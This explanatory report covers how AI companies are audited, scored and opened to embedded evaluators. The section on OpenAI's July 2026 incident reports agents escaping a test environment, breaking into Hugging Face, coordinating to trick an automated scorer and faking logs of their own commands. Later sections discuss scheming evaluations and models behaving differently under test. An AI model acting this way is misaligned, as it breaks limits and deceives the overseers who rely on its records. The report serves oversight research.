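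The first reports came out in late 2024, most of them by large accounting firms. They showed that very different companies can be audited on schedule and that the public can read at least a redacted version of the reports, which is already more than New York City achieved.

It is less clear that the audits have changed how platforms behave. A platform's central duty is to reduce risks by means that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and an auditor has to work out what that means for, say, a video app used by teenagers. It is much easier to confirm that the company wrote a risk assessment and held the meetings described in it. The audits also contributed little to the Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025. The Commission had opened the case in 2023 and published its preliminary findings in July 2024, before the first audit reports appeared.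 Audits may still have prompted unpublicized fixes, and a regulator can use them to decide what to investigate next.

### Which flaws the new laws avoid, and which they repeat

Illinois has dealt with New York City's biggest problem fairly well. Its law defines large frontier developers by numerical thresholds for revenue and computing power. From January 2027, each of them must file a disclosure statement before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. The state will publish a list of those that have filed, and can charge $1,000 a day to any that haven't. Journalists will quickly notice if a famous company is missing. But they can't measure how much computing power a model took to train, so a company close to the threshold could still keep itself off the list, and only its own records would show whether it was right.

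The Illinois auditor also has a legal right to see documents, which New York's auditors lacked, and Illinois's penalties are thousands of times larger. A company can be penalized for failing to follow the framework, so a bad audit can lead to a penalty, unlike a bad impact ratio in New York.

Illinois's law shares a flaw with both older laws: it doesn't set the standard that auditors should apply. New York's law specified what to measure but not what result was acceptable, while the law on platforms sets out duties but no way to measure compliance. Illinois lets developers set their own limits, as long as they address a list of topics. Lawmakers had some reason to leave this open, since a test written into a statute in 2026 might be useless by 2028. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still hard to build evaluations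 that reliably measure what they are meant to. But this is hardest for catastrophic risks, which nobody can safely stage. It is much easier to check whether a planted phrase survives in a backup after thirty days, and a statute could require that check now.

Illinois will need auditors from January 2028. California's criteria for judging auditors are due that same month, and its registry may not open until a year later. The first Illinois auditors may therefore start work before any state has a way to certify or register them, the same gap that led to four kinds of auditor in New York.

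Under all of the enacted laws, the company that pays for the audit also chooses the auditor. The Digital Services Act does the most to reduce this conflict of interest, by limiting how long an auditor can serve the same company to ten years and restricting the other work it can do for that company. Illinois forbids auditors from having a financial interest in the company or charging fees that depend on the results, but they still have an incentive to please the company so that it hires them again the next year.

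### Who should make the rules

The disputes over these laws concern both the audits and which government may require them. The Illinois House passed the Act by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5, with several Republican sponsors (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Trump administration nevertheless strongly opposed state laws on AI developers. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for Congress, which Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026) describes as part of a wider strategy to override state regulation.

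State laws differ only in small ways so far, although the federal objection to them is that a developer trains one model for the whole country and can't comply with fifty different laws. In Levi and colleagues' comparison, Illinois, California and New York all use thresholds of 10^26 calculations and $500 million in revenue. New York's definition of a catastrophe starts at 100 casualties instead of 50. New York and Illinois give companies 72 hours to report an incident and California gives them 15 days, so a company can meet all three deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the same four measures recur in American and foreign laws, including published safety frameworks and risk assessments.

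The objection is stronger for audits. If ten states each required their own auditor, report and redaction rules, ten teams might ask to see how a developer guards its weights, and each additional team is a security risk. The states could avoid this by accepting one another's audits. SB 813 directs California's agency to do something similar where practicable.

Supporters of state laws answer that Congress hasn't produced an alternative. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois, who signed one of the bills, said states had to act because the federal government wouldn't. Governor Gavin Newsom of California called for strong national rules while signing his state's bill.

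In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft takes up the Illinois idea of independent audits and would greatly expand it, according to *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Newsweek reports that the draft would also suspend state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, says this combination of safety rules and limits on the states brings together two of the most contested debates in AI policy.

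If Congress passed the draft in 2027, it could stop the Illinois audits before the first one began. Laws about how chatbots interact with children or how companies store data might stay in force, because they regulate a service rather than the development of a model. Which state laws remained would depend on how courts interpreted that distinction, and there could be a gap in auditing if the federal audits weren't ready when the state ones stopped.

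The Illinois Act already contains a more cautious way to defer to federal rules. A developer can follow a federal law or standard instead of the state one, but only if the state's emergency agency has designated it as substantially equivalent or stricter. To qualify, the federal rules must include independent audits. A company would remain subject to the Illinois audit until the federal one existed, and could then answer to one auditor under one set of rules.

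## How do think tanks assess AI companies, and from what evidence?

The first Illinois audits are more than a year away. Until then, people who want to compare AI companies mostly have to rely on scorecards from think tanks, campaign groups and university researchers. These groups base their scores mainly on documents companies publish and questionnaires companies fill in, so the scores can show that a developer has published a policy on deleting chats, but not whether it actually deletes them.

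### Designing rules, scoring companies and testing products

*Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* points out that "third party risk assessment" could refer to many different activities. Three of them are easy to confuse: designing rules for audits, scoring companies, and testing products. If a company promised to delete chats within thirty days, someone designing the rules would require the auditor to search the backups. Someone scoring the company would check whether it has published a deletion policy. A tester would delete some chats and try to find them again.

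AVERI and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) mainly work on the rules. For example, Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, but a reader can't learn from them which company protects its users best. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) also works on governance questions like these. Robert Trager, who leads its international work, co-wrote the paper on the mutual privacy problem and is also a grader for the scorecard described next, so the same expert may do more than one of these jobs.

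### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that wants to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), it graded nine companies on 37 indicators, which it grouped into six domains. The process had three steps:

1. FLI collected evidence until June 3, 2026. It used model cards, research papers, benchmark results and a survey of the companies, which five of the nine answered.
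2. Seven experts read the evidence and gave each company a grade from A to F in each domain. They decided for themselves how much weight each indicator deserved.
3. FLI averaged the experts' grades and published the averages, but kept each expert's own grades confidential.

No company scored above a C+. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0, Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed.

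Only one of the 37 indicators, "User Privacy", is specifically about privacy. A few others concern security, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report flaws and whether it protects its safeguards from fine-tuning. None of the survey's four parts covers users' data, so the evidence on privacy presumably came mostly from public documents. Two indicators cover whether a company answered FLI's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that FLI had organised.

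The experts graded user privacy as part of a domain called Current Harms, along with eight other indicators that include watermarking, military use and several safety benchmarks. If an expert weights all nine equally and the six domains count equally, privacy makes up 1/54 of the overall score, or just under 2%. A company that went from an F to an A on privacy would then gain about 0.07 points, roughly a quarter of the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

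Anthropic got a B- for Current Harms, the best grade in that domain. The grade covers both privacy and military use, so Anthropic could have done well on one and badly on the other. Some of the experts did criticise its record on military use. FLI publishes the evidence it gave the experts, so readers can look up what they saw about privacy, but not how much it affected the grade. Even an A for privacy alone would rest largely on the company's own statements, and wouldn't show who had opened a user's chats.

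The index also uses benchmark results and records of incidents, so it doesn't reward paperwork alone. FLI found that the reassuring public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match how their companies behaved, and concluded that stated commitments were an unreliable guide to practice. This is a good reason to be cautious about any indicator that depends on a company's policies.

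### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The scoring is easier to follow in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), most of them university researchers. They scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. A company earns one point per indicator by disclosing enough information about that topic, even if it is unflattering. IBM scored 95, the average was about 41, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

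Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, including Anthropic, the researchers gathered public information. They used AI agents to help with the search and manually checked everything the agents found.

About ten of the 100 indicators concern privacy or security. Three cover which user data the developer trains on, how users learn of this, and how long the developer keeps their data. The other seven cover protection against theft of the weights, a procedure for reporting flaws, payments for reported flaws, legal protection for good-faith testers, disclosure of security incidents, and defences against attacks, both in the company's own products and in those that others build. None is specifically about memorisation.

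For the indicator on data retention and deletion, the researchers checked whether each developer disclosed a policy. OpenAI had published one, so it correctly got the point, even though the 2025 court order was making it keep deleted chats while the researchers were working on the index.

Anthropic didn't get that point. It still scored higher overall because it disclosed enough on every topic that OpenAI did, except the deletion policy and payments for reported flaws, and on other topics too. Someone who used the total score to choose the company more open about privacy and security would have missed that OpenAI had disclosed more on those two topics.

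Totals are also hard to compare over time, because Wan and colleagues changed their method between 2024 and 2025. They rewrote many of the indicators, added companies, and stopped requiring every company to submit a report. In 2024, when reports were required, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, which Wan and colleagues describe as a decline in transparency. Some of the decline is real, because a few companies stopped disclosing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer reveals how much computing power and energy it used in training.

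Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a company's score depends considerably on its effort. Companies that prepared their own reports and worked with the researchers to improve their disclosures scored much higher. This is less of a problem for a transparency index than it would be for a safety index, because the effort produces information the public can use. It becomes a problem when a buyer takes IBM's score of 95 as a sign that IBM's models leak less.

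### What developers report about privacy tests

Neither index shows how often developers publish tests for leaks of personal data. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers 186 reports that developers issued when releasing models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. It scores each one from 0 to 3 on seven topics, including bias, environmental impact and privacy. A 0 means no evaluation, a 1 a vague mention, a 2 concrete results with little explanation, and a 3 enough detail to understand the test properly. Two people who independently scored the same 390 items gave identical scores 85% of the time.

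Of the 186 release reports, 154 (83%) contained no privacy evaluation. Only the working conditions of data labelers and content moderators got less coverage. None of the 22 models released in the second quarter of 2025 came with a privacy evaluation. Even fewer reports may have evaluated privacy itself, because the category also includes the reproduction of copyrighted text.

Third-party evaluations don't fill the gap in evidence on privacy. The dataset has 162 third-party results on privacy, compared with 1,388 on sensitive content such as hate speech. Each result covers one model.

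The table shows developers' average scores for privacy reporting next to their grades from FLI. The reports that Reuel and colleagues studied are older than much of FLI's evidence, so the columns don't describe the same models.

| Company | FLI overall grade | FLI grade for Current Harms | Privacy detail in release reports (0 to 3) | Reports scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 0.11 | 9 |
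| OpenAI | C | C | 0.47 | 17 |
| Google | C | C | 1.27 | 15 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | 0.50 | 8 |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | 0.00 | 7 |
| Alibaba | D- | C- | 0.10 | 10 |
| xAI | F | F | 0.00 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | 0.80 | 5 |
| Mistral | F | F | 0.00 | 11 |

Anthropic has the best overall grade in FLI's index, but its privacy score of 0.11 reflects one vague mention of privacy testing in nine reports. DeepSeek failed the index but reported more privacy testing. That doesn't make DeepSeek the safer place for a bank letter, because Reuel and colleagues scored whether developers reported evaluations of their models, not how good the tests were or how companies store conversations. A developer may also run careful tests without publishing the results.

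Across all seven topics, developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. The comparison favors third parties because a developer that doesn't mention privacy gets a 0, while a third party that never tests for it has no evaluation to include in the average. The researchers also included only peer-reviewed third-party papers, which tend to explain their methods.

Reuel and colleagues think developers report little on privacy because there are few reliable ways to measure it. That is a fair explanation for membership inference but a weaker one for extraction, which Google's researchers have tested on several models. Developers' motives probably matter too. One of the ten developers' representatives Reuel and colleagues interviewed said such evaluations often happen only if they help sell a product, affect business results or are legally required.

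### Independence, comparability and money

Scorecards do well on the questions Bogen uses to judge independence. FLI and the university researchers choose which companies to examine and what to ask, and no company can stop them from publishing. They also ask the same questions about every company, so a reader can compare nine or thirteen companies. An evaluator with an access agreement usually sees one company at a time and may have to negotiate what it can say.

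But the companies still control most of the evidence. If a company doesn't answer the survey or publish a policy, the graders can mark it down but can't find out what the company does. A company can also improve its score by writing a better document, which takes much less work than rebuilding an archive so that staff can delete single chats.

Funding for outside assessment can also create conflicts of interest. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small and could easily become dependent on the companies they assess. Donations avoid this dependence but may create another conflict. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum. He describes the forum's members as closely tied to the AI industry through billionaires, their foundations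 and staff who move between the members and the industry. He argues that the rules overlook evaluators' recent jobs and pending job offers, and let donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also points out that the rules can't stop an evaluator from treating a company leniently in the hope of being invited back.

That last worry hardly applies to a scorecard that uses public documents, but the one about donors does. A donation doesn't guarantee a good grade. Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million in 2015, and xAI, which he founded, got an F. Donors' influence over the choice of questions would be harder to notice. FLI devotes a whole domain to existential safety and one indicator to user privacy, which its mission is enough to explain. It explains that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover plans for existential risk. A group that cared mostly about consumers would have built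 a different index and might have ranked the same companies differently.

The transparency index's researchers handled one such conflict well. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team disclosed this, finalised the scores before he started, and had a colleague review his work independently.

### Why access is not evidence

CDT and the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, both published advice in September 2026 on getting something useful out of outside assessment.

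The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* covers proposals ranging from audits of particular uses to a government body that approves models before release. It warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important ways that harm happens, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The Illinois law arguably neglects the harms that affect people most by leaving out deleted chats, and the immunity in an early version of California's SB 813 would have protected companies more than the public. The paper's own example of a badly designed system is New York City's law on hiring software, which it considers too narrow.

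Important AI companies have promised to let outside evaluators see their operations, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* discusses how to make the results useful. In a deletion audit, for example, an evaluator could spend a month in a company's offices and attend every safety meeting without searching a single backup. The company could truthfully announce that it had given an outsider extensive access, but nobody would know whether deleted chats remained in its backups. To produce evidence, the evaluator would need to decide beforehand what result would count as a failure, run a search that could reveal such a failure, and be free to publish the findings.

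The two warnings complement each other. CDT's is about the design of an assessment, but even a well-designed assessment can produce nothing if the evaluator only attends meetings. An evaluator can also collect excellent evidence on a question that matters little to users. Scorecards, by contrast, produce published, comparable results without any access, but most of those results are evidence of what companies disclose.

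### What commissioned tests could add

A think tank could improve its scorecard by paying for tests of the claims it now scores from documents. Several tests don't require a company's permission. Testers could open the same number of ordinary accounts with each company, record where the apps send data, and compare that with the privacy policies. They could ask each company for a copy of the data it holds on a test account and look for gaps. They could also hide instructions in emails to the test accounts and count how often each assistant follows them, using the same attackers and number of attempts for every company.

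Shared links would be an easy place to start. The testers could share 300 chats from each company, each containing a different made-up phrase, then withdraw the links and search for the phrases a month later. If none turned up, the think tank could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of such chats can still be found by that search. If 12 did, the scorecard could show "12 of 300 still online" next to the point for having a deletion policy, and the company would find it hard to improve that number by rewriting its policy.

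The think tank should publish its methods and pass marks before the tests begin, and give companies time to fix any serious flaw before it releases the details. It would probably have to hire a security company to carry out the attacks, and it might struggle to find a good one that doesn't also work for a developer. The testers would also need a safe harbour, and the think tank would have to pay for new tests as the products changed. A company could still pass every test while keeping deleted chats in an archive that customers can't search.

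## What happened when AI companies let outside reviewers in?

A reviewer has to get inside the company to search an archive that customers can't reach. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic let some reviewers in, and they learned things about the companies' models that no customer could have. But the companies controlled what the reviewers could examine and how much of the evidence they could publish, and the published agreements don't include checking what happens to users' conversations.

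### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got out of their test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI then asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to investigate how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) fully describes the terms of the investigation.

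Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to spend two, but OpenAI invited them back twice. They had agreed with the company on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had, and whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing. Six were close to questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. This was the question most likely to give the company an excuse, but it was reasonable to ask because the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way.

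OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the message board the agents had used to coordinate. The reviewers spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for any further data. They also couldn't run the main model, an internal one that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, so its own researchers couldn't use it either.

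Without the extra visits, the reviewers would have seen less than a quarter of the transcripts they eventually received. For the first two visits, OpenAI selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. After the reviewers noted that the set was incomplete, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the reviewers already had.

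To test whether the new set was complete, the reviewers then took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this sample, they estimated that the set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. A deletion auditor needs a similar check on the company's own searches.

### What the reviewers could and couldn't establish

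OpenAI had already disclosed the message board at a security conference on August 5, according to Fortune (2026). It published a 37-page report on August 26, the same day the reviewers published their 91-page report. The reviewers gave the public a count and an explanation from outside the company. They estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could trick it.

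The reviewers also found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. All the cases they noticed were small, obvious experiments. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), the reviewer from Redwood, adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. But auditors normally use logs to see which sites an agent visited, and these cases suggest that an agent may be able to falsify part of its own record. A log kept on a separate system that the agent can't reach would be more reliable evidence.

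The agreement left out several questions that a security auditor would have asked first: how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, how well the company had investigated it, and whether its planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI also set the dates the review covered. They ended on July 13, although the company has said that agents continued to compromise its own systems after that. People with private files on Hugging Face would not have learned from this review whether an agent had opened them.

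Even within the agreed questions, the reviewers had far too much text to read. They handed most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also run about 5% of the agents in the incident. One of the reviewers' agents missed a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another described a malicious act so charitably that its summary was substantially misleading. METR says it can't rule out that the model lied to the reviewers. A competitor's model would have reduced that risk, but OpenAI would have had to let the competitor process its confidential transcripts.

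METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues expect a whole audit at their lowest assurance level to cost about that much. A reviewer who had to pay for the computing might have read far fewer transcripts.

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of its scope and terms. It allowed at most thirty word-for-word quotations of the models' reasoning. The reviewers' private report had included over 100, so they had to paraphrase the rest. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except in the places METR marks.

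The company also commented on drafts, and the reviewers changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR admits that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. This is the worry about evaluators who hope to be invited back, and METR deserves credit for reporting it.

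### How people judged the review

The reviewers called the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says their assessment informed the company's analysis. Platformer points out that OpenAI had no legal duty to publish so much detail.

One online critic blamed OpenAI, not the reviewers, for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The critic wanted reviewers to have access and editorial independence like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested that the law should require both for serious incidents.

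The criticism is fair in that OpenAI set the dates, held the data and decided whether the reviewers could come back. But the company did give them much more data when they asked, and no existing American law would have produced the same report. The arrangement was weak because it depended on OpenAI's goodwill. A company with more to hide could have offered two days and 285 transcripts and refused to provide more.

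### The promise of employee-like access

Two weeks after that report, the leading companies promised more permanent arrangements. In an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators. On September 12, OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge and said that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems.

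Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that evaluators should be able to observe a model during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and talk directly to employees. This access would let them verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments and look for problems it has missed.

Accenture, a large consulting firm, became Anthropic's first partner on September 18. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is to evaluate and attack models, test their safeguards, and assess their alignment, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developer intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic acknowledged that there were still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

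Accenture's independence is open to question. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on its model, Claude. A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes the condition that evaluators hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. A firm of Accenture's size might formally meet that condition, since it is unlikely to rely on any single partner to stay in business. But it would still have a reason to be lenient, as Enron's auditor did when it was also earning consulting fees from Enron.

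METR is a more independent choice. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a six-person METR team employee-like access, with company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also said it was working with SecureBio and was in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

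### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's programme followed on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as partners. METR and Transluce are non-profit evaluators, Apollo studies whether models scheme against their developers, and Goodfire analyses the calculations inside models.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's terms for the other two partners.

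| Partner | What it examines | Access | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and training data, monitoring records, some researchers | It can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently |
| Goodfire | How models work internally, to help monitor and debug training | Model internals | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
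| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts, monitoring records | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts | It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

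This is much more than a customer gets, but it isn't what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must also approve the staff Transluce sends.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four partners seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That might well deter an engineer who wanted to report something awkward.

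OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and can request an official statement about things they learned informally. The lead of its assurance work said the partners were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

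Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomes the programme because OpenAI set it up voluntarily and the partners are credible. But he thinks it breaks Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI didn't mention the pledge and presented the programme as a way of meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which requires much less.

That seems the right reading of what happened in November, although Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. They haven't settled the details.

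The four partners also differ in independence. Transluce is taking no payment, and OpenAI covers only its computing, equipment and workspace. METR's standard policy is also to take no payment. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work could make OpenAI's models safer, but appearing on the same list as METR's doesn't make it an independent check.

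### What evaluators may publish

Companies have given evaluators more freedom over what they publish, but they still keep a good deal of control. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the whole post. Two months later, in the Hugging Face review, OpenAI could remove non-public information, but METR could describe the terms and say whether the removals mattered.

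Anthropic's arrangement is similar. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto METR's conclusions. It can still redact the evidence for them. METR's first report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The evaluators say they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

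Anthropic said that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." It had argued in October that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. The argument is strong in this case, because a full account of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research would also help its competitors do the same.

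However, the redactions leave readers much less able to evaluate METR's conclusions. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Other experts could have reached a different conclusion, but they can't see the evidence, and METR's summary is harder to rely on than it would be if the evidence were clear-cut. METR partly makes up for this with a table that lists which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

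According to NPR, the report still raised concern among researchers about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and some people in the field called for new regulation. A redacted report by a trusted evaluator can therefore inform the public if the redactions leave its conclusions intact.

The trade-secret argument would be much weaker in a privacy audit. If an evaluator found 4,000 deleted chats in an archive, publishing that number wouldn't help a competitor train a better model. A description of an unprotected archive could help a thief, but that is a reason to delay publication until the company has fixed the problem. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked for such a delay in the principles for outside assessors it published in September. The request is sensible if there is a deadline, because without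 one the company could postpone a bad result by fixing the fault slowly.

Apollo's rule about conversations with staff would also matter. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that an old export of users' chats is still on a laptop. The evaluator couldn't publish the remark, but could look for the export and report it if it found it. Without access to the laptop, the evaluator would need OpenAI to confirm the remark. If OpenAI refused, the evaluator could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. Readers would learn that information was missing, though perhaps not that it concerned users' chats.

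Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a larger gap. OpenAI's technical report describes the main model in the Hugging Face incident as an internal research prototype never meant for release. If Transluce found a similar danger in such a model, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report, but not the public or a company like Hugging Face that might be the next target.

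### Closeness and independence

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the fullest case for giving evaluators the same access as employees. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. The paper argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst dangers may appear while a company is using a model internally, and many depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which an outsider can't see. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

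Apollo was already preparing to do this kind of work when it made the argument, so it has a stake in the conclusion. But the example supports the argument, because to work out what had happened in July the reviewers needed OpenAI's transcripts, its message-board records and conversations with its staff, none of which were available through the ordinary product.

The opposing worry is that people who work inside a company come to see things as the company does. They share its offices and tools, need its approval for each new request, and may hope for another contract or a job there. METR's admission about its drafting shows that even evaluators who take no money can feel some of this pressure. OpenAI's protocols for the embedded assessments cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

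Setting the questions in advance would reduce leniency more than keeping evaluators at a distance. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify specific safety claims and report the results publicly. An evaluator who has to say whether a stated claim held up has less room to be lenient than one who writes general impressions after four months of friendly contact with the company. Apollo also warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators get too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

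The company would still choose the evaluator and agree to the claims. California's ASSURE Act would instead have the state assign evaluators. Transluce says embedded assessments can't replace other kinds of public transparency and oversight.

### Whether anyone is checking user privacy or information security

The claims that Apollo wants to check show what the new arrangements are for. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four:

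1. Training didn't encourage the model to subvert its developer.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
4. The company would detect any reasoning that led to it.

A model could pass on all four of these questions while its developer kept every chat that users had deleted. OpenAI's initial assessments cover alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use. Accenture's work for Anthropic covers models and their safeguards. None of the published scopes includes deletion, opt-outs from training, memorised personal data or which employees can read a conversation.

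These reviews deal with information security only marginally. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of how well OpenAI's monitoring catches misbehaving models. That would be relevant to an agent that breaks into other people's systems, as in the Medicare case. Accenture's attacks on Claude might include planted instructions. OpenAI came closest to a conventional security review when it had CrowdStrike, a security company, validate key findings about the Hugging Face incident. But CrowdStrike was advising OpenAI, and its work covered one incident, not the protection of users' data in general.

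The omission isn't surprising, since the companies and most of their partners worry mainly about models that escape human control. But embedded evaluators would be well placed to test some privacy claims. With an employee's login, they could see which chats staff can open, and internal messages might reveal copies the company hasn't listed.

A company that extended these programmes to privacy would also have to log the evaluators' access to users' chats and have someone else check the log.
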